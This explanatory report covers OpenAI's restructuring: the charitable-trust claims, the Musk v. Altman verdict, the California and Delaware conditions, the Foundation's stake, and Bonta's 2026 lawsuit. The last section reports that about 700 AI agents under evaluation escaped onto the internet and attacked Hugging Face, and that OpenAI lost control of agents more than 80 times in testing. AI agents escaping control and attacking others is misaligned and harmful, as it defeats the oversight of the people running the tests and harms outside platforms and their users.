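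OpenAI had evidence against the claim that its nonprofit was a sham. Its lawyers said that virtually all employees had supported Altman's return. The nonprofit had since added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft's observer on the board had no vote and gave up the seat in July 2024. These changes would have made the claim harder to argue, though they do not show that the new board would overrule Altman if it had to.

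By September 2025, Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit's controlling interest to go to independent charities along with its money, which would have addressed both the loss of value and the loss of control. A year earlier, Weissman had made a more radical proposal, in which an expert board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. He saw a strong case for transferring the technology to the State of California at that point, but admitted that the idea was "unorthodox and complicated". Bonta could perhaps have negotiated it in a settlement, but Weissman cited no law that would have let Bonta impose it.

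### Had OpenAI already broken a charitable trust?

EyesOnOpenAI also accused the company of past breaches, starting with the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology to the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* concedes that the new structure was "technically acceptable", because the nonprofit's board still controlled the assets, but objects to the terms. By its account, Microsoft would get 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2% in the meantime.

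OpenAI's lawyers answered in a 13-page letter on 15 May 2025. A journalist obtained the letter and made it public in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The lawyers said the charity's assets were now mainly its equity stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted those stakes. If a charity sells property at a fair price, its duties normally apply to what it receives in return, and the buyer can use the property as it likes. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on whether the 2019 price was fair. The lawyers cited an independent valuation but gave no figures. An outside check matters because the nonprofit's board controlled both the seller and the buyer.

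EyesOnOpenAI said that OpenAI should also have reported the transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers said it had, and cited a filing from 30 November 2020. But OpenAI had announced the new structure in March 2019. If the transfer covered substantially all of the nonprofit's assets, OpenAI had to give notice beforehand, so a filing 20 months after the announcement was too late.

OpenAI never conceded that a charitable trust existed. Its lawyers argued that even if a trust existed, there was no breach, and added in a footnote that the courts were still considering whether Musk's donations had created an enforceable trust. EyesOnOpenAI raised a broader question. A donor can create a trust by attaching conditions to a gift, but EyesOnOpenAI relied on the founding certificate, which dedicates all of the nonprofit's property to its purposes regardless of who donated it.

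Another accusation concerned OpenAI's rewording of its purpose in 2020. The original certificate said that the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI removed this promise soon after Microsoft's first investment. EyesOnOpenAI argued that assets acquired under the old wording remained bound by it, and OpenAI's lawyers did not respond to the point. Still, a breach would be hard to prove, because "when applicable" left the directors a lot of discretion. EyesOnOpenAI itself acknowledged good reasons to be cautious about open-source AI.

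The petition was weakest on federal tax. EyesOnOpenAI argued that investors' profits violated the nonprofit's tax exemption, which forbids using a charity's earnings for private benefit. But Bonta's office had told Musk that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service. OpenAI's lawyers added that charities often own businesses, citing the Mozilla Foundation and the company behind the Firefox browser. The example is imperfect because the foundation owns all of that company and does not share its profits with outside investors.

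### Which state's law governed?

EyesOnOpenAI relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California court recognised an exception to the internal affairs doctrine, to argue that California law applied to the charity's assets. The case involved an executive who said a Delaware company had forced him out for reporting suspected wrongdoing, so it is only loosely comparable. It was also unclear whether OpenAI's restructuring was an internal affair, because giving up control of a subsidiary is both a board decision and a disposal of something valuable.

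OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue the point, and it may not have mattered much, because under either state's law OpenAI's directors would have had to explain how giving up control served the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain cited *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

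### *Musk v. Altman* and the time limit

A federal trial in Oakland, California, could have answered some of these questions but did not. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

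Musk had three years to bring his claims, but the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed, according to Swift and Miller's *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (2026). This finding does not establish whether the conduct was lawful. The jury also left open whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

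The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as "untimely". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before he could reopen the charitable-trust question.

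The time limit that defeated Musk's suit would probably not stop Bonta. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. The jury's finding does not bind Bonta either, since he was not a party to the case and his knowledge was not at issue. If the ten years run from March 2019, the state could sue over the original transfer until 2029. Bonta's own agreement not to object is a much larger obstacle to a suit over the 2025 recapitalization than the time limit is.

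## How did Bonta and Jennings respond?

Neither attorney general appears to have answered CANI by name. Bonta's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Jennings's announcement of her Statement of No Objection mention no outside groups. Bonta's only official act that clearly concerned a CANI project was writing the ballot initiative's title and summary. Both offices dealt mainly with OpenAI, and in October 2025 they let the revised restructuring go ahead on about 20 conditions.

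### The inquiries and the joint letter

Both inquiries began before CANI existed. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, and Bonta's office sent OpenAI questions about the charity's assets that December. Bonta may have started much earlier, because he said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half. That would date its start to about April 2024, months before the press reported OpenAI's plan.

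The offices said little in public while they worked. When The Markup asked Bonta's office whether OpenAI had met the January 2025 deadline for its answers, a spokesperson declined to comment on an ongoing investigation. The same caution may explain why CANI got no public reply, though it may have received a private one.

Bonta's office did answer Musk, turning him down in April 2025 and refusing in June to reconsider. Bonta's own investigation was still open, so the refusals did not mean he thought OpenAI's plan was lawful.

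In September 2025 Bonta and Jennings jointly wrote to OpenAI's board about safety, after a young Californian's suicide and other deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Chatbot safety is an unusual subject for a review of a charity's assets, but OpenAI's mission meant the two offices could treat unsafe products as a failure of the charity. The memorandum Bonta signed the next month includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but sets no standard for how much.

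### What OpenAI promised each state

California's and Delaware's terms are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared them paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for 18 of the 20 commitments it tracked; the other two protect California's interests.

| | California's memorandum | Delaware's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Same |
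| Safety | The company's directors may consider only the mission; a Foundation committee can halt a release | Same |
| Independent directors | A majority of the company's board; within a year, two Foundation directors who are not on that board | Same |
| Notice to the state | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker voting rights for itself or a headquarters move out of California | Same, except for the headquarters |
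| Enforcement | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco | Jennings can sue on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries |
| Local interests | Both headquarters and the charitable assets stay in California | None |

Shareholders other than the Foundation can also vote to remove the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The other shareholders held about 74% of the shares at closing, so they could have reached two-thirds without the Foundation, but only with Microsoft's votes.

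The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Its powers last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and the text published by the California Attorney General lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense, but he would need a court to stop it. The memorandum therefore doesn't settle whether the charity may ever give up control.

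The nonprofit kept more power over safety. OpenAI's directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a director of the company.

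The extent of this power is unclear because the memorandum does not define "safety and security". It cites an unpublished OpenAI board resolution from September 2024 for the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain also regretted that the ban on considering profit does not clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could conflict with its mission.

Both states had the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to be legally binding.

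The memorandum gives Bonta more information than he had before by requiring the company to publish a report on its mission every year and to make its senior staff available to meet his office every quarter. However, it sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

Bonta agreed not to object to the deal on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material facts. If the information proved inaccurate or incomplete, he could argue that he was no longer bound. This is probably his best legal route to reopening the deal.

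### Which requests succeeded

Neither office publicly answered the appeals point by point, so the results below come from comparing the requests with the final terms.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the original plan | Meta and EyesOnOpenAI | Met: OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Not For Private Gain | Partly met: it appoints the company's board and has a veto on safety, but no longer manages the business |
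| At least $97.4 billion for independent charities | EyesOnOpenAI | Partly met: the stake was worth more, but went to OpenAI's own Foundation |
| Sue OpenAI and freeze the restructuring | EyesOnOpenAI | Refused |
| Dissolve the nonprofit, or at least pay other charities | Public Citizen | Refused |
| Stop OpenAI from moving assets into a corporation | CANI, reportedly | Refused, since the business became a public benefit corporation |

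The groups disagreed about how valuable the partial successes were. Not For Private Gain considered the deal "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the original plan. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony counts against the idea that the nonprofit never acts, but he did not describe the committee stopping anything the company badly wanted to do.

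### What the Foundation's stake was worth

The Foundation received 26% of a company worth about $500 billion, or about $130 billion. At the $300 billion valuation in EyesOnOpenAI's petition, from about six months earlier, the same stake would have been worth $78 billion.

It makes more sense to compare the stake with the $97.4 billion that EyesOnOpenAI wanted as a minimum. The Foundation got a third more than that in dollars. But it fell short as a share of the company, because $97.4 billion was about 32% of OpenAI when it was valued at $300 billion, and 32% of $500 billion is roughly $160 billion. The comparison is rough, because the $97.4 billion came from a bid that Musk made when OpenAI's most recent completed funding round had valued it at $157 billion.

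The Foundation got more than OpenAI first intended. In January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly expected to receive about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain put at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

It is harder to say whether $130 billion was a fair price. The nonprofit's old stake was reportedly only about 2%, but its claim to profits above the cap might have been worth nothing, or trillions of dollars if AGI proved as profitable as OpenAI hoped. OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps or how many shares the Foundation would get from its warrant, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair. Bonta's memorandum is premised on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, and Jennings's announcement gives no valuation.

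The warrant may also tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution, as Not For Private Gain warned. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The Foundation's safety committee decides whether to delay models, and delays could make a payout less likely.

By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. In March 2026 the Foundation had announced it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.5% of the stake's value. The law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, which may explain part of the gap.

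### Calls to reopen the deal

On 6 May 2026, during the *Musk v. Altman* trial, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation's board was protecting those assets. *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from coalition member Economic Security Project, quotes Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity as saying that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta.

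Aguilar's accusation matters because Bonta had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts. The release cites text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. To rely on these messages, Bonta would have to show that his office did not know the facts in October 2025 and that they would have affected his decision. The release does not establish either point.

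EyesOnOpenAI also asked Bonta that month to examine OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), OpenAI signed the $20 billion deal about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it doesn't forbid contracts with companies in which directors have invested. Whether the Cerebras deal was improper depends on who approved it and whether the price was fair.

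Bonta does not appear to have replied publicly to either request, and there is no sign that he has reopened the agreement.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with the 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed it had met eight more. It rated three as potentially broken: the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Many of these ratings are guesses, because the contracts and meetings are secret.

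The dispute over independent directors depends largely on the memorandum's wording. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI passes a test based only on employment. But several other directors have business ties to it, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026 and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the company's own board decide whether such ties could compromise a director's judgment.

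OpenAI met another commitment on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He became the second director, after Kolter, to serve only the nonprofit. The Foundation's other nine directors still sit on the company's board as well and have duties to the company, and they can easily outvote Christiano and Kolter.

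*OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October, a year after the deal. It evidently comes from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since its writers refer to the coalition's May letter as their own. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That seems fair for the board, since the memorandum required only one more director.

The memorandum gives less support to their objections on safety. They object that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over about two years. But the memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate, and it does not require the company to keep any particular team. They also say that the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee, but it is the company that must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the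 final say on what those are. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company, so the board may never ask for much.

### Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026

The first serious test of the safety promises came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Decisions like this seem to fall within the Foundation's authority over safety, but OpenAI has not said whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings.

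Bonta's office announced an investigation in September. On the 30th, the day his office served a subpoena on OpenAI, Bonta told a business conference that the matter was "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not on charity law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions, which he could also have alleged against a company that had never been a charity. The complaint's introduction mentions neither the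 memorandum nor the Foundation's duties as a charity.

He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI withheld information, it may also have broken its promise in the memorandum to give Bonta "timely information about its operations".

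Using other laws had practical advantages. To enforce the memorandum's safety clause, Bonta would have to prove what the directors had considered when making decisions. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what it did. That law also carries penalties, which the memorandum lacks.

Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting each person whom OpenAI misled. Bonta has also asked for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and court orders to end the practices and remove the danger to the public. Such orders could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, regardless of what the Foundation's safety committee decides.
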